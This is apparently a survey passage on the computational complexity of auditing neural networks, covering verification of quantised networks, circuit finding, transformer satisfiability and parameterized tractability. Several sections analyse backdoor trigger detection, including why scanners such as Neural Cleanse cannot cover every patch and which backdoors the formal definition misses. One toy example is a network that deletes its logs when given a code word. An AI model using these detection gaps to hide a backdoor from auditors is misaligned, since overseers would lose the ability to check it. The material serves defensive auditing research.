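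Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Alsmann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this mismatch can invalidate a guarantee. Rounding might also change how hard verification is. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks, which store numbers in a fixed number of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

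Alsmann and colleagues think that many readers misunderstood this result. They show that the question remains NP-complete if the network is already quantised. It stays in NP because an unsafe input has a limited number of bits and can be checked by running the network once. The complexity rises to PSPACE only if the specification can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is a separate part of the problem. Writing the number 1,000,000 takes only a few characters, but an input can then be a million bits long, so an unsafe input can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. An auditor of a network with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers faces the NP-complete version.

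### Circuits that match the network everywhere

The small-circuit problem goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the circuit has to match the network on every input, but the proof needs a network with many input neurons. The clique network from the local proof has only one, so checking every input takes two runs, and the global problem for that network is still in NP.

Adolfi and colleagues start from the minimum DNF tautology problem. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins terms with "or", and each term joins variables or their negations with "and". The formula is a tautology if it is true for all values of its variables. The problem is to decide, given a tautology of this form and a number k, whether some k of its terms form a tautology by themselves. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when each term contains only three variables or negated variables.

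For a formula with V variables and T terms, the network has 3V + 2T + 2 neurons:

- V input neurons, one for each variable.
- 2V variable neurons, one that copies each variable and one that negates it.
- T term neurons, each active when its term is true, and a single guard neuron, which adds up all the variable neurons with bias −(V − 1).
- T gate neurons, each active when both its term neuron and the guard are active.
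- One output neuron, which gives 1 if any gate is active.

On every input, exactly one neuron in each variable's pair is active, so the guard receives V ones and outputs 1. If a circuit lacks any variable neuron, some input makes the guard output 0 and the circuit fails. The auditor can therefore remove neurons only by dropping terms, and each dropped term removes two neurons, its term neuron and its gate. Since the formula is a tautology, the full network outputs 1 on every input. Some circuit of at most 3V + 2k + 2 neurons also does so if and only if some k of the terms form a tautology on their own.

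For example, the construction in the proof turns the formula "p, or (not p and q), or not q", whose terms are shorter than those in the proof, into a network with 14 neurons. For k = 2, the question is whether 12 neurons are enough.

| Terms kept | Input on which the circuit fails |
|---|---|
| "p" and "not p and q" | p = 0, q = 0 |
| "p" and "not q" | p = 0, q = 1 |
| "not p and q" and "not q" | p = 1, q = 1 |

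No 12-neuron circuit is correct on all four inputs, but each of these three is correct on three of them. An auditor whose dataset lacked p = 0, q = 1 would accept the second one. With a larger formula, the circuit may fail on only one input.

Researchers have found circuits that look faithful on a test set but behave differently from the network on other data, which they call an interpretability illusion. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between the local and global problems partly explains such illusions. The explanation is only partial because a search that requires a circuit to work on just one dataset could return one that fails on another even if global circuits were easy to find. The complexity result does explain why adding more test inputs is a limited remedy. The question stays in NP for any finite list of inputs, but the claim also stays local. Like the local problem, the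 global one has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP.

### A rule for placing a safety property

Until recently, researchers proved the complexity of each such property separately. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag gives upper bounds for all of them at once. The theorem covers statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and known constants. The difficulty of deciding such a statement depends on its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for all" at the front. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form one block. A statement with one block is in NP if it starts with "there is" and in co-NP if it starts with "for all". A statement with two blocks is in Σ₂ᵖ if "there is" comes first and in Π₂ᵖ if "for all" does. Each further block adds one level of the polynomial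 hierarchy.

A ReLU network fits into such a statement because y = relu(z) means the same as

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

A formula with one such line for each neuron describes the whole network, and its length grows in proportion to the network's size. The input determines every neuron's value, so the variables for these values can go in the same quantifier block as the input. To place a property in the complexity hierarchy, an auditor writes it as a formula and counts the quantifier blocks.

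| Property | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Some permitted input gives an unsafe output | There is an input | NP-complete |
| Two networks agree everywhere | For all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| The output does not depend on certain secret inputs | For all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Raising one input never lowers the output | For all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Some patch forces a chosen class | There is a patch, for all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
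| Every input has a small change that alters its class | For all inputs, there is a change | In Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |

The rule gives only an upper limit, because a property can turn out easier than its wording suggests. Wurm is therefore wrong to write that a property lies at the level its quantifiers dictate "and nowhere else". Every entry marked "complete" needed its own reduction to prove hardness, and the last row has no hardness proof yet.

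The complexity of the property in the third row depends on how it is worded. An auditor could use this property to check that a network ignores the date, by running two copies on requests that differ only in the date. Wurm considers the exact condition too strict for trained networks, since almost all would fail it by a negligible amount, and proposes a tolerant version in which every output from one group of inputs must lie within a distance δ of some output from the other group. This adds a "there is", so the property moves up to Π₂ᵖ. If the auditor instead requires any two requests that differ only in the date to give outputs within δ of each other, the statement contains only "for all", and by Wurm's rule it stays in co-NP.

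### Looking for a hidden trigger

So far a trigger has meant a complete input that sets off a behaviour. The trigger of a backdoor is usually a fragment, such as a few pixels in the corner of an image, that forces the network's answer whatever the rest of the input is. In Wurm's definition of the detection problem, the auditor has a network, a set of input positions called the patch, a finite list of values that may go there, a set of permitted inputs, and a target class. The auditor must decide whether the patch can be filled in so that the network assigns every permitted input carrying it to the target class.

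The question has the form "there is a patch such that for all inputs", so it is in Σ₂ᵖ. To prove it complete, Wurm builds a network from a logical formula φ with m clauses. Some of its variables belong to the patch, and the others make up the rest of the input. From each input z the network computes two values, both limited to the range from 0 to 1:

- "z" has the value 2(z − ½).
- "not z" has the value 2(½ − z).

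A clause's value is the sum of its terms, capped at 1, and M is the sum of the values of all m clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of true clauses. The network outputs the target class when M is below m − ½, which for such inputs means at least one clause is false.

One example is φ = (¬u ∨ ¬v) ∧ (¬u ∨ v), where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The patch is u, the rest of the input is v, m is 2 and the threshold is 1.5.

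| Patch u | Rest of input v | ¬u ∨ ¬v | ¬u ∨ v | M | Target class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With u = 1, the clauses reduce to "not v" and "v", and v cannot satisfy both. This holds for fractional v too, because at most one of the two values is above zero, so M never exceeds 1. The patch u = 1 is therefore a trigger. With u = 0, both clauses are true for every v, so u = 0 is not a trigger.

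A patch forces the target class exactly when no setting of the remaining variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a patch exists is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Because the network takes linear time to build, trigger detection is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Why a robustness verifier is not enough

Existing verifiers check robustness properties, such as whether the class stays the same for every input in a region. One such check is enough to test one candidate patch, so the natural way to look for triggers is to call a verifier repeatedly. Tools such as Neural Cleanse work in roughly this way, searching heuristically over patches and testing each one.

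A large patch has too many possible fillings to check one by one. Even with a perfect verifier that answered instantly, an auditor probably couldn't detect triggers in polynomial time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with such a verifier form the class Δ₂ᵖ. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ reduces to trigger detection, so if trigger detection were in Δ₂ᵖ, all of Σ₂ᵖ would be too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Δ₂ᵖ. Most theorists consider this very unlikely, although assuming that it doesn't happen is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

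A scanner that makes only polynomially many checks must therefore give a wrong answer or no answer on some networks. Checking every pattern is still feasible when the patch is tiny, because ten binary pixels need at most 1,024 checks. A worst-case theorem also doesn't establish how often a heuristic search fails on real backdoors. Cryptographic constructions that hide a planted backdoor from every efficient detector are a separate matter.

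### Triggers between the allowed values

Many detection tools let each patch value vary continuously and follow the gradient towards a patch that works. Wurm uses the formula "u or not u or u" to show that this can find triggers outside the allowed values. The formula's single clause is true for both u = 0 and u = 1, so M = 1 in both cases. This is above the threshold of ½, so the network has no trigger among the allowed values. At u = ½, however, the values of "u" and "not u" are both zero. M falls to 0 and the network outputs the target class, so a continuous search would report a trigger in a clean network.

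In this network, M is below the threshold at ½ and at every other u between 0.25 and 0.625. This interval covers more than a third of the range, so a search would not need unusual luck to find such a value.

Wurm suggests that this may explain the common problem of such tools reconstructing "triggers" nobody planted. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary images. Their pixels have 256 brightness levels, so an attacker could enter a value near ½, and the tool would have found a real weakness. It is more convincing for inputs such as text, where a point between two words corresponds to nothing a user can type. Whether the continuous version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard is an open question.

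### What the definition of a trigger leaves out

The toy network that deletes its logs shows some of the limits. Its inputs are a code word x₁, a date x₂ and an administrator's signature x₃. With x₁ and x₂ as the patch, the answer is yes, since setting both to 1 deletes the logs with or without a signature. With x₁ alone as the patch, the answer is no, because the code word does nothing on the wrong date. The auditor has to name the right positions in advance. (Searching over positions as well would not raise the complexity class, because the positions can join the "there is" block.)

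The answer is also yes with x₃ as the patch, even though the signature is the control the designers intended, so the definition doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate command. It also doesn't require the network to behave normally without the patch, so a network that assigns every input to the target class counts as having a trigger.

The definition is too narrow in other respects. The patch must work on every permitted input, so the definition excludes a backdoor that fails on one image in a million, even though it would be almost as useful to an attacker. It also excludes triggers that change with the input, triggers that consist of a topic or writing style rather than fixed values in fixed positions, and hazards that unfold over a series of actions rather than in a single classification. A perfect trigger detector that found nothing would therefore rule out only one kind of backdoor.

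### When the weights can change

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Hardware faults, compression and further training alter weights slightly, so an auditor may want to know whether any small change could make the network unsafe. Wurm lets each weight vary within an interval and asks whether some choice of weights and permitted input gives an unsafe output.

"There is" occurs twice, and the two quantifiers form a single block. When only the input is unknown, it is multiplied by known weights. An unknown weight, however, multiplies an activation that is also unknown, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two connections in a row that share one weight θ, which may lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The output is θ², which equals 2 only if θ is √2, a number that has no exact form as a fraction or finite decimal. An activation pattern and a linear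 program, which were enough evidence for reachability, are therefore no longer enough.

Questions like this belong to the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and is probably larger. Wurm proves that the weight question is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, in which each neuron passes on its sum unchanged. When the weights are fixed, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming answers all the usual verification questions in polynomial time.

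The proof turns equations into a network. Earlier work showed that two kinds of equation are enough, a + b = c and a × b = 1, with each unknown confined to a short interval. Each unknown becomes the weight on a connection from an input of 1 to a neuron, so the neuron's value equals the unknown. Equations of the first kind are linear, so the auditor's definition of "unsafe" can include them directly. For each equation of the second kind, the network uses an extra weight q on two connections. One starts from the input of 1 and gives q, and the other starts from the neuron for a and gives q × a. The definition of "unsafe" then requires q = b and q × a = 1. The network can reach an unsafe output exactly when the equations have a common solution.

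The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the intervals allowed for the weights shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Deciding the corresponding safety claim, that the output is safe for all weights in the intervals and all permitted inputs, is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ when the network has ReLUs. Many exact verifiers translate a network into linear constraints with some binary variables. That translation fails if the weights are also variables, and no other translation into such constraints can have polynomial size unless ∃ℝ = NP.

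The ∃ℝ result requires a weight that occurs on two connections, as in image-processing networks that apply the same filter everywhere. Wurm leaves open the cases where every weight occurs once and where only one weight changes. The result also requires weights that vary continuously. If each weight comes from a finite grid, the changed weights can be written down and serve, with an activation pattern, as short evidence, so the question is back in NP. The result therefore describes analogue hardware, whose weights drift continuously, better than a flipped bit in digital memory.

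The same distinction between discrete and continuous values affects repairs. Deciding whether changing at most k weights would make a network safe on every input is in Σ₂ᵖ if the weights lie on a finite grid. For continuous weights, Wurm shows only that the problem is in a class one quantifier alternation above ∃ℝ. A tool that searches over continuous weights and then rounds them has to verify the rounded network again.

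### Transformers

Unlike a multi-layer perceptron, which has a fixed number of inputs, a transformer reads sequences of any length, so "every input" covers infinitely many sequences even when each symbol comes from a finite alphabet. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer encoder, which reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one sequence. If "accept" stands for a dangerous output, this is the reachability problem again.

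With no limit on length or precision, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, answers correctly for every encoder. The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which the task is to decide whether given types of tile, with rules about which may be neighbours, can form a triangular pattern that starts with one particular tile and ends with another. Such patterns can record the steps of any computer program, one row per step, so solving the puzzle in general would mean predicting whether any program ever stops. Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that accepts exactly the valid patterns, reading each one row by row as one long sequence. One attention head looks up the next tile, another looks up the tile in the same column of the next row, and ReLU layers check the rules.

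*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head picks out a single position. Both papers' results depend heavily on what is limited.

| Sequence length | Precision | Does the transformer accept any sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
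| At most n, with n written as a number | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |
| At most n, with n counted as part of the problem's size | Any | NP-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unlimited, single-position attention | Fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with at most an exponential amount of memory. Theorists have proved that both classes contain problems outside P. The problems in these rows are hard for these classes, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP, whereas most of the earlier results depend on an unproved assumption.

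Fixed precision makes the question decidable because an encoder with finitely many values can't map every long sequence to a different state. If it accepts a very long sequence, it also accepts a shorter one with some stretches cut out. Sälzer and colleagues show that, for encoders whose position signals repeat periodically, the shortest accepted sequence is at most exponentially long in the encoder's size. In Bergsträßer and colleagues' model, attention can select the leftmost or rightmost match before or after a given position. This lets a small transformer count to 2^(2ᴺ), and the shortest sequence it accepts can be that long.

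A deployed language model will never read a sequence of that length, because its context window limits how many tokens it can read. Even a window of a million tokens is small compared with the number of weights in a large model, so a dangerous prompt that fits in the window is short evidence, which one run can check. The fourth row therefore applies to most audits. For these audits, certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete for a transformer, as it is for a perceptron.

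Sälzer and colleagues prove their hardness results for hardmax attention, which gives all its weight to the positions with the highest scores. They leave open whether the same results hold for softmax, which real models use and which spreads the weight smoothly. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can carry out any computation, which suggests that using softmax does not by itself avoid the hardness results. However, the proof is for an idealised model in which attention scores grow with the logarithm of the sequence length and are never rounded.

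Softmax makes verification harder in practice. Many verifiers carry linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, but linear bounds on softmax are loose because it divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates the exact worst case for one row of attention when each score may vary within its own interval. In small experiments this took less than a tenth of a second, against 1.8 to 19.2 seconds for one looser method. The bound for the whole network is still not exact, because the calculation treats the scores as varying independently, while in a transformer they all depend on the same input. Verifiers of this kind are incomplete, meaning they can certify some safe networks but have to leave others undecided, so even the undecidability results don't rule them out.

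## Which limits on size make an audit feasible

In most real audits, some quantity is small. The network may be shallow, the suspected circuit may have a dozen neurons, or the trigger may fit into nine pixels. An audit can still be feasible if its running time grows exponentially only in that small quantity. Whether an algorithm can achieve this depends on the quantity, and several plausible candidates do not help.

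### Small circuits in large networks

In the clique network from the small-circuit proof, the depth, the weights and the numbers of inputs and outputs are fixed, and the output bias and the circuit's size and width depend only on k, the size of the clique. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the small-circuit problem is W[1]-hard even if all these quantities are parameters at once. It is therefore also hard if only one of them is a parameter. An algorithm that needed only the depth to be small, for example, would also work when all the quantities were small, which is impossible unless FPT = W[1].

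The same holds for ablation. For clamping and patching, the proofs use many input neurons, so they leave open whether having few inputs would help. Adolfi and colleagues also consider necessary neurons, meaning a set of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Finding such a set is W[1]-hard even if depth, inputs, outputs, weights and k are all small.

Finding a sufficient circuit is feasible when the network has few neurons in total, or when its depth and width are both small. In both cases the algorithm tries every circuit. A network with five layers of six neurons has 30 neurons and about a billion circuits, which a computer can check. With 100 neurons per layer, it has 2⁵⁰⁰ circuits, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, which is too many to check.

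These theorems don't cover a limit on width alone. A narrow network is easy to search if its activations can take only a few values. The auditor works through the layers in order and records, for each pattern of activations that deletions can produce, the fewest neurons needed to produce it. With w neurons per layer and V possible values per neuron, each layer has at most Vʷ patterns, and for each pattern there are at most 2ʷ choices of which neurons to delete in the next layer. For 100 layers of ten neurons that output only 0 or 1, this takes at most 100 × 4¹⁰ steps, about 105 million, although the network has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits. With 8-bit activations the bound rises to about 10²⁹. The bound also grows exponentially with width, so the method is impractical for layers with thousands of neurons.

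### Whether a behaviour survives the loss of neurons

Circuit robustness is the question of whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a suspect set H. A simplified network from the proofs of Adolfi and colleagues shows why this is hard to decide. It uses the four-vertex graph again, with edges 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4. An output of 0 means the system refuses a dangerous request.

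- Four vertex neurons each output 1.
- Four edge neurons are each active only if both their vertex neurons are present.
- Four NOT neurons are each active only if their edge neuron is silent.
- The output neuron gives 1 only if all four NOT neurons are active.

In the full network every edge neuron is active, so the system refuses. The refusal fails only if all four edge neurons become inactive while the NOT neurons stay in place. Removing any one of the twelve hidden neurons doesn't cause this, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would miss the weakness. Removing a pair causes it in exactly three of the 66 possible cases: vertex neurons 1 and 3, vertex neurons 2 and 3, and vertex neuron 3 with edge neuron 1-2. A randomly chosen pair would therefore expose the weakness less than 5% of the time.

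For any graph, the minimum number of removals that breaks the refusal equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. If H contains all the hidden neurons, robustness is the complement of the ablation problem, so it is co-NP-complete.

An auditor might settle for an estimate of how many removals the behaviour survives. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a fixed error c unless P = NP, although their summary of results lists the approximation question as open. A short argument confirms the result. One can build a single network from 2c + 1 separate copies of the graph. If the smallest cover of one copy has s vertices, the smallest cover of all the copies together has (2c + 1)s, and an estimate within c of that number determines s exactly.

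The problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable in k either. The earlier ablation network built from cliques shows this, but the vertex cover network can't, because vertex cover is easy for small k.

A small H does help, because the auditor can test every subset of it. The table gives the number of subsets to test for one input and the time needed at one millisecond per run.

| Suspect neurons | Most neurons removed at once | Sets to test | Time |
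|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 26 | 26 | About 67 million | 19 hours |
| 40 | 40 | About 1.1 × 10¹² | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166,667,500 | 46 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 | About 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 44,000 years |

The tests are independent, so 1,000 processors would cut 35 years to 13 days, but the last row would still take 44 years. Each test would probably take longer than a millisecond on a large model. A search can stop once it finds a fatal set, but guaranteeing robustness requires running every test.

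### Robustness on every input

The main text of Adolfi and colleagues' paper says that the global version is also tractable when H is small. The appendix proves this only when the number of inputs is small too, and the summary table matches the appendix. The appendix's algorithm tests every subset of H on every combination of input values, so 20 suspect neurons and 20 binary inputs require up to 2⁴⁰ tests.

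The extra condition is needed unless P = NP. Suppose a network has a single last hidden neuron, h, that outputs 1 if the input satisfies a given logical formula and 0 otherwise, and the network's output copies h. The only suspect is h, and k is 1. Removing h makes the output 0 on every input, so it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether the formula has no solution is co-NP-complete. An algorithm that ran in time f(|H|) times a polynomial would decide this in polynomial time, because |H| is always 1. The argument also works for continuous inputs if h comes from a network, built by Wurm, that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one.

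The global question is nevertheless no higher in the hierarchy than the local one. Adolfi and colleagues place it in Π₂ᵖ, but a tighter bound follows from the definition. One set of neurons and one input on which removing them changes the output are short evidence for "no", so the global question is in co-NP. Since it is also co-NP-hard, it is co-NP-complete. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder because it combines "there is" with "for all", while robustness involves only "for all".

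The auditor can avoid testing subsets one by one by adding a switch d to each suspect neuron. The neuron then computes relu(z − Bd) instead of relu(z), where B is larger than z can ever be. With d = 0 the neuron works normally, and with d = 1 it outputs zero. The auditor can then use a verifier to check whether any input, with at most k switches set to 1, makes the modified network's output differ from the original's. For 1,000 suspects, this means solving one verification problem with 1,000 extra yes-or-no variables instead of 10¹⁵ separate problems. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but a solver may be able to rule out many subsets at once.

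### Circuits reported for real models

Some published circuits are small enough to test exhaustively. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to find the parts responsible for particular tasks. One circuit, which closes a string with the right quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly. Twelve nodes have 4,096 subsets, so if each test takes a millisecond, an auditor could test the removal of every subset on one input in about four seconds.

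The circuits that Hadad and colleagues found in small image classifiers had up to a few dozen components. Checking every subset of 36 components would take about two years at the same speed, while checking only the 7,806 subsets with at most three components would take eight seconds.

These sizes are for circuits already found. An exhaustive search for 12 such nodes among 10,000 would have to test about 2 × 10³⁹ sets. The pruning method avoids this search but doesn't guarantee that its circuit is the smallest or the only one that produces the behaviour.

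Circuit sizes from different papers are also hard to compare. In the weight-sparse transformers, a node is a row or column of a weight matrix, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. A circuit with 12 attention heads would also have 4,096 subsets, but each head contains many such nodes, so we would learn less from the test about which nodes matter. Small circuits in models trained to be sparse are at most weak evidence about ordinary dense models. Sparse training is inefficient, and a developer who has already trained a dense model would have to train a separate sparse model to benefit from it.

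### Counting candidate triggers

For triggers, the natural quantity to limit is the number of ways to fill the patch. A patch with p positions and g allowed values for each has gᵖ possible fillings, and each may need a verification run.

| Patch | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels, 2 values each | 512 |
| 3 × 3 pixels, 256 values each | About 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000 |
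| 3 tokens from the same vocabulary | 10¹⁵ |

Testing 512 candidates at one minute per run takes eight and a half hours. If the auditor doesn't know where the patch is, they also have to test each candidate in all 676 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, which increases the time to 240 days.

The auditor can avoid most of these verifier runs. A trigger must work on every permitted input, so the auditor can reject a candidate if adding it to one ordinary image fails to put that image in the target class. Each such test takes a single run of the network, and only candidates that work on many images need a verifier. But even at a billion candidates per second, testing 5 × 10²¹ of them would take about 150,000 years.

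When there are few candidate patches, an auditor can show that no trigger exists with short evidence, which "none exists" claims usually lack. For each of the 512 patches, the auditor can publish one image on which it fails, and a sceptic can check all 512 in seconds. Showing that a trigger does exist is harder, because the patch has to force the target class on every permitted image. A small patch therefore removes the search over patches but not the difficulty of verifying one. Even with an empty patch, deciding whether the network assigns every permitted input to the target class is co-NP-complete.

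### Few inputs

One quantity that can be small in verification is the number of inputs, d. A controller that reads five sensors has d = 5, whereas a 28 × 28 image has d = 784.

When d is small, the auditor can list the regions of the input space on which the network is linear. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off across a line, and these lines divide the plane into regions. The first layer is linear inside each region, so the second-layer neurons divide that region in the same way. A linear program then checks each final region for an unsafe output. The table gives the largest possible number of regions for one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and an upper bound for two hidden layers.

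| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

For a network with h hidden layers of n neurons, the method takes about nʰᵈ steps, times a polynomial. This is polynomial if h and d are fixed, but the exponent of n grows with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm has a running time in which d appears only in a factor separate from n, even for one hidden layer. Each additional hidden layer makes the problem hard for a higher class in the series W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on.

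The proof encodes a clique problem in a network with only k inputs. Each vertex of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour. Each vertex also gets a whole number, chosen so that different pairs of vertices have different sums. The network adds up narrow spikes of height 1. One kind of spike occurs where input c is close to the number of a vertex with colour c. The other occurs where the inputs for two colours add up to the sum of the numbers of two vertices that have those colours and are joined by an edge.

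In the four-vertex graph, vertices 1 to 4 have the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Vertex 1 is red, vertex 2 is green, and vertices 3 and 4 are blue. The inputs (1, 2, 4) hit three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, at 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, so the output is 6. The inputs (1, 2, 8) hit three vertex spikes but only one edge spike, so the output is 4. The output can exceed 5 only if the graph has a clique with all three colours, so an auditor who checks whether any inputs produce such an output is solving the clique problem.

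Each hidden neuron in this construction has only a few nonzero weights, none very large. Froese and colleagues conclude that sparse, small weights don't help in the worst case. A weight-sparse transformer's circuits may be easier to read, but sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that a verifier can handle the model.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially the fastest possible method. This conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the W[1]-hardness result doesn't require.

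Limiting a network to one input does not make an audit feasible if its depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that finding an input with a positive output is still NP-hard for such networks. In their proof, the input records k choices as its digits in base n. Successive layers extract the digits one at a time, and the rest of the network checks the choices against a formula.

Restricting the kind of network sometimes makes an audit more feasible than restricting its size does. If no weight after the first layer is negative, the network computes a convex function. Froese and colleagues show how to compute such a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. This takes polynomial time if the change in the input is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in all inputs. If it is measured by the largest change in any one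 input, the computation takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d.

### Narrow and tree-like networks

Limiting the width to four neurons per layer doesn't make verification tractable either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a deep network of this width can produce a specified output is NP-complete, even with only one input between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because the output never changes direction as the input increases. The problem's complexity is still open for widths 2 and 3 with arbitrary inputs.

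The proof stores a whole assignment of true and false in the single input. It writes the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. These digits leave a gap between the numbers whose first digit is 1 and those whose first digit is 3, and the network's output can change gradually inside the gap. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions.

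An input that lies in a gap encodes no assignment, so the network has to reject it. Bournez and colleagues do this with a block two neurons wide, which they apply n times for n variables. The block's final output is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid numbers. The remaining layers extract the digits and test the clauses of the formula one after another. A longer formula requires more layers, but no layer needs more than four neurons.

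This also means that limiting treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, is not enough to make verification feasible, although many hard graph problems become easy when treewidth is small. If each layer has at most four neurons and connects only to the next, the network's treewidth is at most 7, so verification is NP-hard even at small constant treewidth. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives an algorithm for a problem in training that is efficient when treewidth is small, though its running time grows extremely fast with the treewidth. That algorithm works on the graph of the architecture, whereas verification also depends on the numbers passing through the network, and in a narrow network one number can carry a lot of information.

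*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network with four neurons per layer can carry out any computation when it repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether such a system ever reaches an unsafe state. If the auditor limits the number of repetitions, and that number counts towards the problem's size, the question is back in NP.

### Undecided ReLUs

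The most useful small quantity for verification is the number of undecided ReLUs, which depends on the permitted inputs as well as the network. Before searching, a verifier can calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's sum that hold for every permitted input. If the bounds show that the sum is never negative, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if they show that it is never positive, the ReLU always outputs zero. A ReLU is undecided only if the bounds allow its sum to have either sign.

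With u undecided ReLUs, there are at most 2ᵘ activation patterns, and a linear program can check each one. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in u, however many neurons the network has. Having few inputs also limits the number of cases. As *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes, m ReLUs in one layer with d inputs create at most 2ᵐ regions and also at most about mᵈ, so the smaller bound limits how many regions an algorithm has to list.

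The toy network that deletes its logs has two hidden neurons, A = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and B = relu(x₃). If all three inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, B is decided because x₃ is never negative, but the sum for A ranges from −1 to 1, so A is undecided and the verifier has two cases to check. If the auditor considers only unsigned requests on other dates, then x₂ = x₃ = 0 and the sum for A is x₁ − 1, which is never positive. Both neurons then output zero and the output neuron's sum is −1, so the verifier needs no search to certify that the network never deletes its logs in response to these requests.

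Most leading verifiers use branch and bound to try to avoid checking all 2ᵘ cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The verifier first calculates a range that contains every possible output but may be too wide. If the whole range is safe, the network is safe. If part of it is unsafe, this may be a false alarm, so the verifier splits the problem in two and calculates a tighter range for each half. It can do this by treating one ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also describes splitting the range of an input, which suits networks with few inputs.

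The running time depends on how many splits each branch needs before its range is safe. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls these depths, across all branches, the verdict boundary. No branch needs more splits than the network has ReLUs. If every branch of a safe network is settled after 20 splits, the verifier has about a million cases to check, even if the network has 100,000 ReLUs. If every branch needs 100 splits, the verifier has about 10³⁰ cases to check.

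An auditor can often keep u low by making a narrower claim. If the claim covers only one photograph and tiny changes to its pixels, many ReLUs are decided because each sum can change only a little. A claim about a trigger covers every permitted image that carries the patch. The pixels outside the patch can vary over their full range, so many more ReLUs are likely to be undecided, and each of the 512 checks for a small patch may take far more computation than an ordinary robustness check.

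## Weaker questions that can be answered, and what the answers guarantee

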